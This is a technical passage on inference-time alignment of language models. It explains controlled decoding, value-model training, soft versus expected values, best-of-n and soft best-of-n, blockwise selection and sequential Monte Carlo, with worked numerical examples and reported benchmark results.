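Unlike DPO and reward distillation, controlled decoding leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It trains a second network, the value model, to score partial responses, and uses the scores to adjust the frozen model's probabilities at each token. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the token's probability. Adding a score to a token's logit therefore multiplies its probability by the exponential of the score, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

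The exact token rule for π* has this form, with the added score equal to the soft value of the extended prefix divided by β. Soft values require too much computation, so the distribution a controlled decoder samples from depends on what its value model learns instead.

### From attributes to rewards

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted a model's text to have a chosen attribute a, such as a formal tone. For a prefix s and a candidate next token z, Bayes' rule gives

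P(z|s,a) ∝ π_ref(z|s) P(a|s,z).

The last factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if it begins with s followed by z. To learn it, Yang and Klein took complete texts with known labels, cut each one off at every point, and trained a classifier to predict the label from the beginning alone.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, GPT-2 Medium had to write a second that kept the metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. They trained one classifier for each property and multiplied the three probabilities, which is exact only if the properties are independent given the prefix. FUDGE met all three conditions 44% of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-2 21%, and the unmodified model never. The automatic checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. In one successful line, "pretty" came before "clear", which put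 the rhyme on the tenth syllable. A classifier that scored only the text so far would not have favoured "pretty" for this reason.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended the idea to any reward. They use the expected value of a prefix,

U(s) = E[r(y)],

where the average runs over the reference model's completions of s. At each step, they look for the next-token distribution π that maximises

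Σ π(z|s) U(s,z) − U(s) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)), with the sum over all tokens z.

The first two terms are the gain in expected value from drawing the next token from π instead of π_ref. The last is the usual penalty, applied to one token. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the unique optimum is

π(z|s) ∝ π_ref(z|s) exp(U(s,z)/β).

The proof repeats the derivation of π* with next tokens in place of whole responses. The rescaling constant is then a sum over the vocabulary, which is small enough to compute. In practice, a value model U_θ approximates U, and the sampler adds U_θ(s,z)/β to each token's logit.

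Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step is often too slow. Yang and Klein score only GPT-2's 200 most probable tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the unscored tokens and gives them the value of the current prefix, as if choosing one would not change the expected reward.

### Two ways to train the value model

The first method, CD-FUDGE, draws responses from the reference model, scores each finished response, and trains the value model to predict that final score from every prefix. For a response of T tokens with prefixes s_1 to s_T, the loss is

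L_F = ½ Σ (U_θ(s_t) − r(y))², with the sum over t from 1 to T.

A single completion gives a noisy estimate of a prefix's average reward. In the four-response example, completions of A get a reward of 0 nine times in ten and 2.77 otherwise. But squared error is lowest at the mean of the targets, so with enough samples the prediction for A settles at 0.1 × 2.77 ≈ 0.28. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss equals, on average, the gradient of the loss against the true expected values, and that training converges to those values under regularity conditions. The responses have to come from the reference model, because the value model learns the average reward of completions from whichever model generated them.

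The second method, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's expected value is the average of the expected values one token later:

U(s) = Σ π_ref(z|s) U(s,z).

The loss trains each prediction towards this average,

L_Q = ½ Σ (U_θ(s_t) − v_t)²,

where v_t is Σ π_ref(z|s_t) U_θ(s_t,z) while the response is unfinished and r(y) at its end. The gradient treats v_t as a fixed number, although it comes from the same network. In the example, the value model first learns the rewards of the complete responses. The target for A is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2.77 = 0.28, and the target for the empty prefix is the average of 0.28 and 0.69, or 0.49.

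CD-Q's targets contain no sampling noise from the rest of the response, and it can be trained on responses from any source. But each training step needs the reference model's probabilities and a value for every possible next token. The targets also depend on the value model's own predictions, so an error near the end of a response can spread to earlier prefixes.

### Expected values do not give the aligned distribution

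In the theorem, U(s,z) is the average reward when the reference model finishes the response without help. The rule is therefore optimal for a sampler that steers one token and then stops steering, but a controlled decoder keeps steering. Mudgal and colleagues note that their tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level objective behind RLHF and DPO, and the four responses show how much this matters.

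With β = 1, the expected values of A and B are 0.28 and 0.69, and their exponentials are 1.32 and 2. The reference model gives each first token a probability of 0.5, so the chance of starting with A is 1.32/3.32, or 0.40. The second token completes the response, so the value of the response is its reward and the rule is exact at this step. The probability that 2 follows A is 0.64, the same as under π*.

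| Response | π_ref | Tilt by expected value | π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.45 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| A2 | 0.05 | 0.254 | 0.356 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.222 |
| B2 | 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.222 |
| Starts with A | 0.50 | 0.398 | 0.556 |

Steering by expected value shifts the first token's probabilities in the wrong direction. A has a low expected value because the reference model rarely follows it with 2, but the steered sampler does so 64% of the time. The soft value accounts for this. After A, the steered continuation has an average reward of 1.77 and a KL penalty of 0.86, and the difference, 0.92, equals A's soft value.

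In this case, tilting by expected value scores 0.76 on the RLHF objective. The reference model scores 0.49 and the maximum is 0.81, so tilting by expected value keeps about 85% of the possible gain. At β = 0.5 it keeps only about half, and it starts with A 30% of the time, compared with 87% for π*. At β = 10 its score and the maximum are both 0.49. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the soft value approaches the average reward as β grows and the highest attainable reward as β goes to zero. The expected value is therefore a good substitute for the soft value when the tilt is weak or when a prefix's completions have similar rewards.

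Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, prove the failure with a similar tree. Its left branch always earns 0.1, and its right branch earns 1 in 5% of completions and 0 in the rest. The expected values are 0.1 and 0.05, so as β shrinks, controlled decoding always goes left and earns 0.1, whereas π* goes right and earns 1. They add that controlled decoding can end up further than π* from the reference model if the reference model rarely goes left. This is correct, but their formula for the divergence of π* includes only the choice of branch. π* also has to pick the rewarded 5% of completions, which adds log 20, or 3.0, to its divergence. With that included, controlled decoding has the larger divergence only if the reference model goes left less than about 5% of the time.

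### FUDGE's original rule is exact for one reward

FUDGE multiplies by a probability instead of the exponential of an average reward, and this makes it exact in a case where controlled decoding is not. Suppose that exp(r(y)/β) = c P(a|y) for some constant c. Averaging both sides over the reference model's completions of s gives

exp(V(s)/β) = c P(a|s),

where V is the soft value. The constant disappears in the rescaling, so FUDGE with a perfect classifier samples from π* for the reward r(y) = β log P(a|y). Zhao and colleagues obtain the same result.

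In the example, attribute probabilities of 1/16 for A1, 1 for A2 and 1/8 for each of B1 and B2 are proportional to the weights exp(r). A perfect classifier would give the prefix A a probability of 0.9/16 + 0.1 = 0.156 and the prefix B a probability of 0.125. This ratio of 1.25 to 1 gives A its correct chance of 0.556.

Mudgal and colleagues suggest the log-probability that a response is safe as one possible reward. With that reward and β = 1, FUDGE would use the logarithm of the average probability, while CD-FUDGE uses the average of the logarithms, so the two methods target different distributions. The average logarithm is −2.50 after A and −2.08 after B, so B again scores higher.

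The method is exact only at the strength of tilt the classifier was trained for. A developer could strengthen the tilt by raising the classifier's output to a power k, but exact sampling would then require the average of P(a|y)^k over completions, which differs from P(a|s)^k. Yang and Klein note that scaling the classifier's logits would break their Bayesian factorisation, and they avoid it.

### Learning the soft value

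Both of Mudgal and colleagues' training methods need only a small change to learn soft values. In CD-FUDGE, the value model can predict exp(r(y)/β) instead of r(y), and the sampler can multiply by the prediction directly. In CD-Q, the average over next tokens becomes

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(z|s) exp(V(s,z)/β),

which for A gives 0.92, as before. Zhao and colleagues describe both approaches. They call the factor exp(V(s)/β) the optimal twist function, a term from statistics for a function that reweights partial samples so that they follow the final target.

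The exponential makes the first approach hard to train. At β = 0.1, an extra point of reward multiplies the target by about 22,000, so a few good responses dominate the squared error, and a prefix whose good completions never appeared in the sample gets a value that is far too low. Contrastive twist learning, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, avoids regression on these targets. It raises the value model's score on prefixes of responses from π* and lowers it on prefixes that the current value model makes likely. The two effects balance when both sets of prefixes have the same distribution. The method needs samples from π* before it can produce them, so training has to start with rejection sampling or with weighted samples that approximate draws from π*.

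Another approach, SIXO, trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of π* samples from prefixes of reference samples. The ideal classifier's logit is log(π*(s)/π_ref(s)), which equals V(s)/β minus a constant. For A, the logit is log(0.556/0.5), or 0.11.

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, trains a value model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards after each prefix, and the sampler computes the average of exp(r/β) from that distribution. For A, the value model would learn a 90% chance of reward 0 and a 10% chance of reward 2.77. Training is then ordinary classification with fixed targets, and the same value model works for every β.

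When a response is simply right or wrong, with a reward of 1 or 0, the distribution reduces to p, the chance of a correct answer. The expected value is also p, so controlled decoding and Q♯ need to learn the same number and differ only in how they use it. Controlled decoding multiplies a token's probability by exp(p/β), whereas the exact factor is

1 − p + p exp(1/β).

Suppose β = 0.1, and one token leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and another 5% of the time. The exact rule favours the first token by a factor of 10, and controlled decoding by a factor of 90. If the chances are 2% and 1%, the exact rule favours the first by a factor of 2.0, and controlled decoding by 1.1. Controlled decoding therefore pushes too hard where the reference model already has a fair chance of success, and too gently on hard problems where that model almost always fails.

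Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), with a 1-billion-parameter value model steering 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Test and frozen model | Frozen model, % correct | Controlled decoding, % | Q♯, % | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
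| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ was only slightly more accurate, but it diverged less than half as much from the frozen model in every case. The divergences fit the calculation above. The accuracy gap is harder to attribute to the soft value, because Q♯ also trains differently. When Zhou and colleagues replaced its classification loss with a squared error, accuracy on held-out validation problems fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, about as much as Q♯'s lead over controlled decoding.

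In another of their tests, freezing the model mattered far more than the choice of value. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. A model trained on next-token prediction learns to pick the first step at random and then follow that arm to its end, so with d arms it is right one time in d. Controlled decoding and Q♯ both brought accuracy close to 100%. Two methods that fine-tuned the model, including a variant of DPO, did no better than chance, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected paths. The only real decision is the first step, and a value model can learn it without having to undo what the frozen model has learned.

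Reinforcement learning can also train the added scores. *Universal Reasoner* (2025) attaches a small module to a frozen model's logits and trains it to maximise the RLHF objective for the combined system. At the optimum, the module's output is the scaled soft value. In principle, the combined system then samples from the target distribution, but training the module requires a reinforcement learning loop again. *LLMdoctor* (2026) instead derives a reward for each token from the frozen model's behaviour on preference data, then trains a small guide model on those rewards.

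### Values from a model that is already aligned

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) also argues that scoring prefixes by the reference model's completions underestimates promising ones. Its method, Transfer Q*, uses an already aligned model, such as one trained with DPO, to complete the response after each candidate token, and scores the token by the average reward of those completions. A variant is for when the available model was aligned to a different reward.

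Q*, the intended estimation target, is the highest expected reward any policy could reach from a prefix, with no KL penalty. It overshoots the soft value. The table shows how each kind of score affects the first token when it tilts the reference model at β = 1. B's value is 0.69 in every row, because both of its completions earn the same reward.

| Score for a prefix | Value of A | Chance of starting with A |
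|---|---|---|
| Average reward, reference model finishes | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Soft value | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Average reward, π* finishes | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Highest possible reward | 2.77 | 0.89 |

Transfer Q* uses the third score but tilts the aligned model instead of the reference model, so it is controlled decoding with an aligned model as its reference. In the example, if the aligned model is exactly π* and the second tilt has the same strength as the first, the chance of starting with A rises to 79% and A2 gets 76% of the probability. Relative to the original reference model, the target is π* for β = 0.5, which is more concentrated and starts with A 87% of the time. Transfer Q* falls short of this target for the same reason that controlled decoding falls short of its own.

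Chakraborty and colleagues report up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding. Part of that gain may come from the stronger tilt towards high rewards, since an aligned model is already tilted that way before decoding starts.

A value model trained only on the reference model's responses may be inaccurate on the better prefixes that steering makes common. Liu and colleagues therefore train one value model, use it to steer the frozen model, collect the steered responses, and train again on those. This improves coverage, but the new value includes the benefit of steering without its KL penalty. After the first round of steering, A's completions average 1.77, because 2 now follows A 64% of the time. If the second round tilts the reference model with that value, the chance of starting with A goes from 0.40 to 0.75, past the correct 0.56.

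Q♯ gets the better coverage without this side effect. During training, the steered model generates a response up to a random point, and the reference model generates the rest. The prefixes then resemble those that occur during decoding, while the completions still come from the distribution that defines the soft value.

### How accurate learned values are

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS as both the frozen model and the starting point for the value model. When the reward was the length of the response, tokenwise control with either training method gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than PPO, DPO or IPO. On helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise control was little better than those baselines, but using the value models to choose between whole blocks of tokens worked much better.

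Mudgal and colleagues tested how much the value models had learned by using them to pick the preferred answer in 1,500 pairs from Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, training pairs | Accuracy, test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.804 | 0.709 |
| CD-FUDGE value model | 0.632 | 0.629 |
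| CD-Q value model | 0.624 | 0.631 |

The pairs contained complete responses, for which the expected value, the soft value and the reward are all the same. The drop from 0.71 to 0.63 therefore occurred because the value models failed to reproduce the reward model they were trained on. The choice between expected and soft values can't explain it, and neither can the difficulty of predicting how a response will end. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. Training the value models on Reddit conversations instead of Anthropic's may also have contributed.

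Later value models do better on the same kind of data. Liu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value model to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Anthropic HH. With GPT-4 as judge, their twice-trained value model beat the unsteered model in 77.5% of comparisons, while a FUDGE-style value model won 64.9% and online DPO won 72.5%. They found it more efficient to adjust the probabilities of short blocks than of single tokens, so their results are weaker evidence about token-by-token control.

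*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the same tilting rule for this family of methods and notes that they differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared several sources of value while steering every token. One was ARGS (2024), which trains no value model and applies an ordinary reward model directly to unfinished text. The comparison used 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 ordinary ones from AlpacaEval. A separate reward model graded the answers, and higher scores are better.

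| Source of the value | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary requests | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.5 | 1.8 | −21.2 | −18.0 |
| ARGS | −3.5 | −9.6 | −17.3 | −18.1 |
| Transfer Q* | −4.5 | −2.9 | −18.4 | −18.7 |
| CD-FUDGE loss | 13.0 | 3.1 | −6.4 | −12.4 |
| Aggregate loss | 16.3 | 5.5 | −3.8 | −8.5 |

ARGS and Transfer Q* made answers to ordinary requests worse than they were without steering, while value models trained for steering helped throughout. But after the first few tokens, the value model trained with the CD-FUDGE loss predicted almost the same value for every token, so its predictions were little help in choosing between candidates.

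The aggregate loss is Hu and colleagues' remedy. It asks only that the average of the predictions along a response match the final reward:

L = ((1/T) Σ V_θ(s_t) − r(y))².

This lets the predictions vary from token to token, and Hu and colleagues say it gives more faithful value estimates. However, the loss does not determine the values. In the four-response example, it is zero for any value v of the prefix A, as long as A1 gets −v and A2 gets 5.55 − v. The loss therefore does not constrain the preference between A and B at the first token, and it makes the gap between A1 and A2 twice the true difference in reward. For two responses that differ only in the last of T tokens, the gap would be T times the true difference. The better scores must come from how the network happens to spread the reward over the tokens, and they are not evidence that it has learned expected or soft values.

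Hu and colleagues also found that steering every token is rarely best. Their method steers only where the frozen model is uncertain about the next token, and it usually scored highest with 20% to 80% of tokens steered. If the soft values were exact, steering every token would maximise the objective. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect partly to noise in the value model. Where the frozen model is nearly certain, there is little to gain from steering, and an error in the value can still push it towards a bad token. The grader came from the same series of reward models as the one used in training, which may have inflated the steered answers' scores, although a check with GPT-4o showed similar trends.

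### How errors build up over a response

A small error at each token can become a large one over a whole response. Let W(s) be the factor that the value model assigns to a prefix, so that the sampler picks z with probability proportional to π_ref(z|s) W(s,z). Let A(s) be the average of W(s,z) over the reference model's next tokens. If the value model is correct on complete responses, multiplying the token probabilities together gives

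P(y) = [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / A(∅)] × Π W(s)/A(s),

where ∅ is the empty prefix and the product runs over the unfinished prefixes of y after it. The bracket is proportional to π*(y). With exact soft values, W(s) equals A(s) everywhere and the product is 1. When the four-response example uses expected values, the ratio is 1.32/2.5 = 0.53 for the prefix A and 1 for B, which accounts for the whole difference between the two distributions.

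If every ratio along a response of 500 tokens is 1% too high, the response becomes about 145 times too likely, before rescaling. An error of 0.2% per token makes it 2.7 times too likely. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) prove that, in the worst case, the work of sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps T unless the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between W and A, is small. An error on the order of 1/T is small enough to avoid such growth. Golowich and colleagues show that even when every value is within a constant factor of the truth, a sampler in general needs a number of value queries that grows almost as fast as the square of the response's length. With exact values and a two-token vocabulary, it would need only one query per generated token.

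Neither result helps a decoder that writes a single response from start to finish. Zhu and Lu prove that such a decoder cannot come arbitrarily close to π* unless its value model is perfect. To get closer with the same value model, it has to keep several candidates or be able to reject what it has written.

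## Drawing several candidates: best-of-n, blockwise selection and particle methods

A decoder that draws several candidates can discard the bad ones. The candidates can be whole responses, blocks of a few dozen tokens, or partial responses extended in parallel.

### Best-of-n and its distribution

Best-of-n draws n complete responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no value model and no training beyond the reward model's. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution for the case in which no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the reference model has a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. Then

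π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws scores higher than y, and the second is the chance that they all score lower. If several responses tie, the formula gives their combined probability.

In the four-response example, best-of-2 returns A1 only if both draws are A1, which has probability 0.45² = 0.2025. It returns A2 if at least one draw is A2, which has probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. B1 and B2 share the remaining 0.70 equally.

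Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. If A2's reward rose from 2.77 to 100, best-of-2 would still return A2 9.75% of the time, while the aligned distribution π* would give it a probability close to 1.

The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive it, replace each response y with its quantile, u = F(y). If every single response is very improbable, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n has density n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density,

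log n + (n−1) E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For best-of-2 in the example, the divergence is 0.139 and the bound is 0.193. The gap can be much larger. With two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is small, which is plausible for long answers but not for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", one of their test cases. Published curves of reward against KL that relied on the formula therefore made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was.

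Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats the reference model at most n times out of n + 1, because each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n. They compare this with a sampler that keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold. If one draw in ten passes, that sampler needs ten draws on average, wins 95% of the time and has a divergence of 2.30. Best-of-10 uses the same number of draws and wins less often, at most 91% of the time, but its divergence is at most 1.40. A threshold sampler with a divergence of 1.40 would win only 88% of the time, so best-of-n has the higher win rate at equal divergence.

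### How close best-of-n comes to the aligned distribution

The table compares best-of-n with the aligned distribution in the example, with β = 1.

| Distribution | A1 | A2 | B1 and B2, each | Average reward | KL from π_ref | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.203 | 0.098 | 0.350 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.041 | 0.185 | 0.387 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
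| π* | 0.200 | 0.356 | 0.222 | 1.29 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

Best-of-4 diverges from the reference model as much as π* does, but its average reward is lower because much of that divergence comes from replacing A1 with B1 and B2, which are only slightly better. No value of n scores above 0.62 on the objective.

Best-of-4 looks better than π* when measured by win rate. If the higher reward always wins and ties count as half, best-of-4 beats the reference model 73% of the time, while π* beats it 70% of the time. Win rate depends only on the order of the rewards, and best-of-n also uses only that order. Beirami and colleagues also found, in an example with three responses, that best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL even though its probabilities could differ greatly from those of π*.

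A theoretical result suggests that best-of-n nearly matches the aligned distribution when responses are long. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) study a simplified language model that draws every token independently from one distribution p, with a reward that is a sum of token rewards. They set n = exp(Tδ), where T is the response length and δ is the allowed divergence per token. As T grows, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the aligned distribution with the same δ, divided by T, goes to zero.

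The argument uses token frequencies. A response whose token frequencies follow a distribution q other than p appears with probability roughly exp(−T KL(q‖p)). A sample of exp(Tδ) responses will therefore usually include responses with frequencies up to a divergence of δ from p, but none much further away. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest reward among them, and the aligned distribution achieves the highest reward possible within a given divergence.

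Yang and colleagues prove that a model whose average reward is close to that of π* also has a similar distribution, provided it diverges no more from the reference than π* does. If its average reward is lower by ε, its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/β. Best-of-4 has an average reward 0.24 below that of π*, and its divergence from π* is also 0.24.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with rewards that are sums over neighbouring steps. This is closer to a real language model, but the number of draws still grows exponentially with length. For 200 tokens with a divergence of 0.05 per token, n is about 22,000. Both theorems also divide the divergence by the length, so the total divergence between the two distributions can keep growing as long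 as it grows more slowly than the response length.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also ask when the two distributions agree exactly for responses that consist of a single step. The density n u^(n−1) is what one gets by tilting an even spread of quantiles by exp((n−1) log u). Best-of-n therefore equals π* if the reward at quantile u is

r = b + β(n−1) log u,

where b is the highest reward. They prove that, when the rewards of independent draws are always distinct, this is the only case. The shortfall from the highest reward must then follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n−1), so even a reward of the right shape matches at only one n for each β. If the same reward applies to d equally likely responses instead of a continuum, a small divergence of order 1/d² remains.

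At finite n, other rewards can produce a clear gap. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Mroueh and Nitsure of finite cases in which best-of-n does not necessarily approximate the aligned distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n earns clearly less than the highest reward possible for its divergence until n reaches about 50, and by then it returns the best response 92% of the time. As in the four-response example, the best response is rare and has a much higher reward than the others.

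Yang and colleagues report much better agreement in simulations with random probabilities and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two distributions stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5. Random rewards seldom give one rare response a much higher reward than the rest, so the simulations provide little evidence about tasks in which only a few responses are good.

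### Soft best-of-n

A small change makes best-of-n converge to the aligned distribution. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and, instead of always keeping the best, picks response i with probability

exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β), with the sum over the n draws.

This is the formula for π* with the sample in place of all possible responses. The method approaches ordinary best-of-n as β goes to zero, and a single draw from the reference model as β grows.

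*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence of this distribution from π* satisfies

KL(π*‖π_{n,β}) ≤ log(1 + c/n),

where c is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by the square of its mean. In the example c is 2.01, so the bound is 0.18 for ten draws and 0.02 for a hundred. No better rate than 1/n is possible in general.

| Number of draws | Chance of A2, best-of-n | Chance of A2, soft best-of-n |
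|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.356 |

As n grows, best-of-n passes the target of 0.356 and keeps rising, whereas soft best-of-n approaches it from below. Exact rejection sampling needs only about seven draws on average here, but soft best-of-n uses a fixed number of draws and does not require knowing the highest possible reward in advance.

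A small β still requires many draws, because a selection rule can only return a response that is in the sample. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that the divergence with n draws is at most ε if β is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). With 100 draws and ε = 0.1, the guarantee holds when β is at least 0.27. At β = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 55,000 draws.

Wang and colleagues also describe best-of-Poisson, which returns the best response from a random number of draws. If the reward is the quantile u and the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/β, the chance that no draw exceeds u is exp(−(1−u)/β). The derivative of this is proportional to exp(u/β), the same tilt as in π*. The only discrepancy comes from the chance of making no draws, which is 0.00005 at β = 0.1. The match depends on rewards being evenly spread, so the method suits rewards already converted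 to quantiles.

### Selecting block by block

Best-of-n has to finish every candidate before it can choose, and it may need a very large n to reach a high reward. Mudgal and colleagues proposed a blockwise version of controlled decoding that chooses after every M tokens. It draws K continuations of that length from the frozen model, scores each extended prefix with the value model, keeps the best and repeats until the response ends. If M covers the whole response and the value model matches the reward model, this is best-of-K.

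Blockwise selection generates about as many tokens as best-of-K, but a user can start reading after the first block. It can also reach high rewards with a much smaller K, because the effects of the selections add up. Choosing among six candidates for each of three blocks allows 216 possible combinations, though the decoder generates only 18 blocks. Each block adds at most log K − (K−1)/K to the divergence. With K = 6 the bound is 0.96 per block, so three blocks add at most 2.88, close to the bound of 2.93 for best-of-50.

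However, the decoder relies on the value model at the end of every block. In the four-response example, suppose each block is one token, K = 2, and the decoder uses exact expected values, which are 0.28 for A and 0.69 for B. The decoder then starts with A only if both candidates are A, which happens 25% of the time. After A, at least one of the two candidates is 2 with probability 0.19, so the decoder produces A2 with probability 0.0475, which is less than under the reference model. Best-of-2 on whole responses has the same divergence, 0.14, but an average reward of 0.76 instead of 0.65. With soft values, which rank A above B, the blockwise decoder would produce A2 14% of the time.

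In their 2024 experiments with PaLM 2-XXS, Mudgal and colleagues compared the method with best-of-K, PPO, and online versions of DPO and IPO. When the reward was response length, blockwise selection with a CD-Q value model and K = 6 achieved about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. The CD-FUDGE value model did much worse in the same role. Mudgal and colleagues suspect this was because its length predictions for finished responses were far noisier.

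When a larger PaLM 2 model judged responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection with either value model clearly beat the trained baselines but did not match best-of-K. Results were similar for summaries of Reddit posts, although IPO was the only trained method compared there. These rewards are harder to predict from a partial response than length is, so blockwise selection may have fallen behind best-of-K because its value models were less accurate.

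A DPO-trained model normally generates one response, so Mudgal and colleagues also applied best-of-K to DPO's responses to give it the same generation budget as blockwise selection. For K = 4, 8 and 16, blockwise selection from the original model still gave a better trade-off on length, and its advantage grew with K.

These plots show estimates of the actual divergence for PPO, DPO and IPO, but upper bounds on it for best-of-K and blockwise selection, so the last two methods may have done better than the plots suggest. The bound can be loose; in the one-token example above, it is 0.39 and the true divergence is 0.14.

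Larger blocks gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested. Beyond that, Mudgal and colleagues expected the savings over best-of-K to disappear. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reaches the opposite conclusion in a theoretical model where tokens are independent and a sequence's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. There, selecting each token separately works far better than selecting whole blocks, because a long block with an average reward well above the mean is very rare. The two findings are compatible because each token's reward is known immediately in the theoretical model, so short blocks carry no risk. In text, the decoder has to predict how the response will end, and a longer block lets it see more of the response before choosing.

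### Sequential Monte Carlo

Blockwise selection keeps one candidate after each block and discards the rest for good. Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, carries a whole population of partial responses forward and weights them so that errors in the value model cancel by the end. As before, W(s) is the factor the value model assigns to a prefix s, and for a complete response it is exp(r/β). The basic algorithm starts with N empty responses, called particles, and repeats three steps:

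1. Extend each particle s by one token z drawn from the reference model.
2. Give the extended particle the weight W(s,z)/W(s).
3. Draw N particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The algorithm copies particles with high weights and tends to drop those with low weights. Once the responses are complete, it returns one of the remaining particles at random.

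Along any complete response y, the weights multiply to

[W(s_1)/W(∅)] × [W(s_2)/W(s_1)] × … × [exp(r(y)/β)/W(s_{T−1})] = exp(r(y)/β)/W(∅).

Each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. With enough particles, the output therefore approaches π* as long as the value model gives positive values to prefixes and exact values to complete responses. The model's accuracy on prefixes affects only how many particles the algorithm needs.

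Suppose we run 1,000 particles with expected values in the four-response example, so that W is 1.32 for A and 2 for B. After the first round, about 398 particles start with A, whereas under π* 556 would. At the second token, about 358 of these become A1 and 40 become A2, while the other 602 particles become B1 or B2. The weights are now 1/1.32 for A1, 16/1.32 for A2 and 1 for both B responses. These weights correct the error at the first token, and A2 has a weight of 482 out of a total of 1,356, or 35.6%, which is exactly its probability under π*.

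If the algorithm resamples only after the responses are complete, and then returns one of them, it is soft best-of-n. Resampling along the way moves computation away from unpromising beginnings before the model spends tokens finishing them. The algorithm can also sample tokens with the steered token rule instead of the reference model, using weights to correct for the difference. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, note that this can reduce the number of particles needed if the value model is good.

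### How many particles an imperfect value model needs

Zhu and Lu also find that when the Bellman error, the value model's mismatch from one step to the next, is on the order of 1/T, the running time of sequential Monte Carlo grows as T²/δ and with the sixth power of L. Here δ is the permitted error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and L is the largest factor by which the value can change in one step.

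Their theorem requires the error to be small at every prefix. Golowich and colleagues replace this with an average condition. Their bound on the total variation error with N particles is

T × √(C(D + 1)/N).

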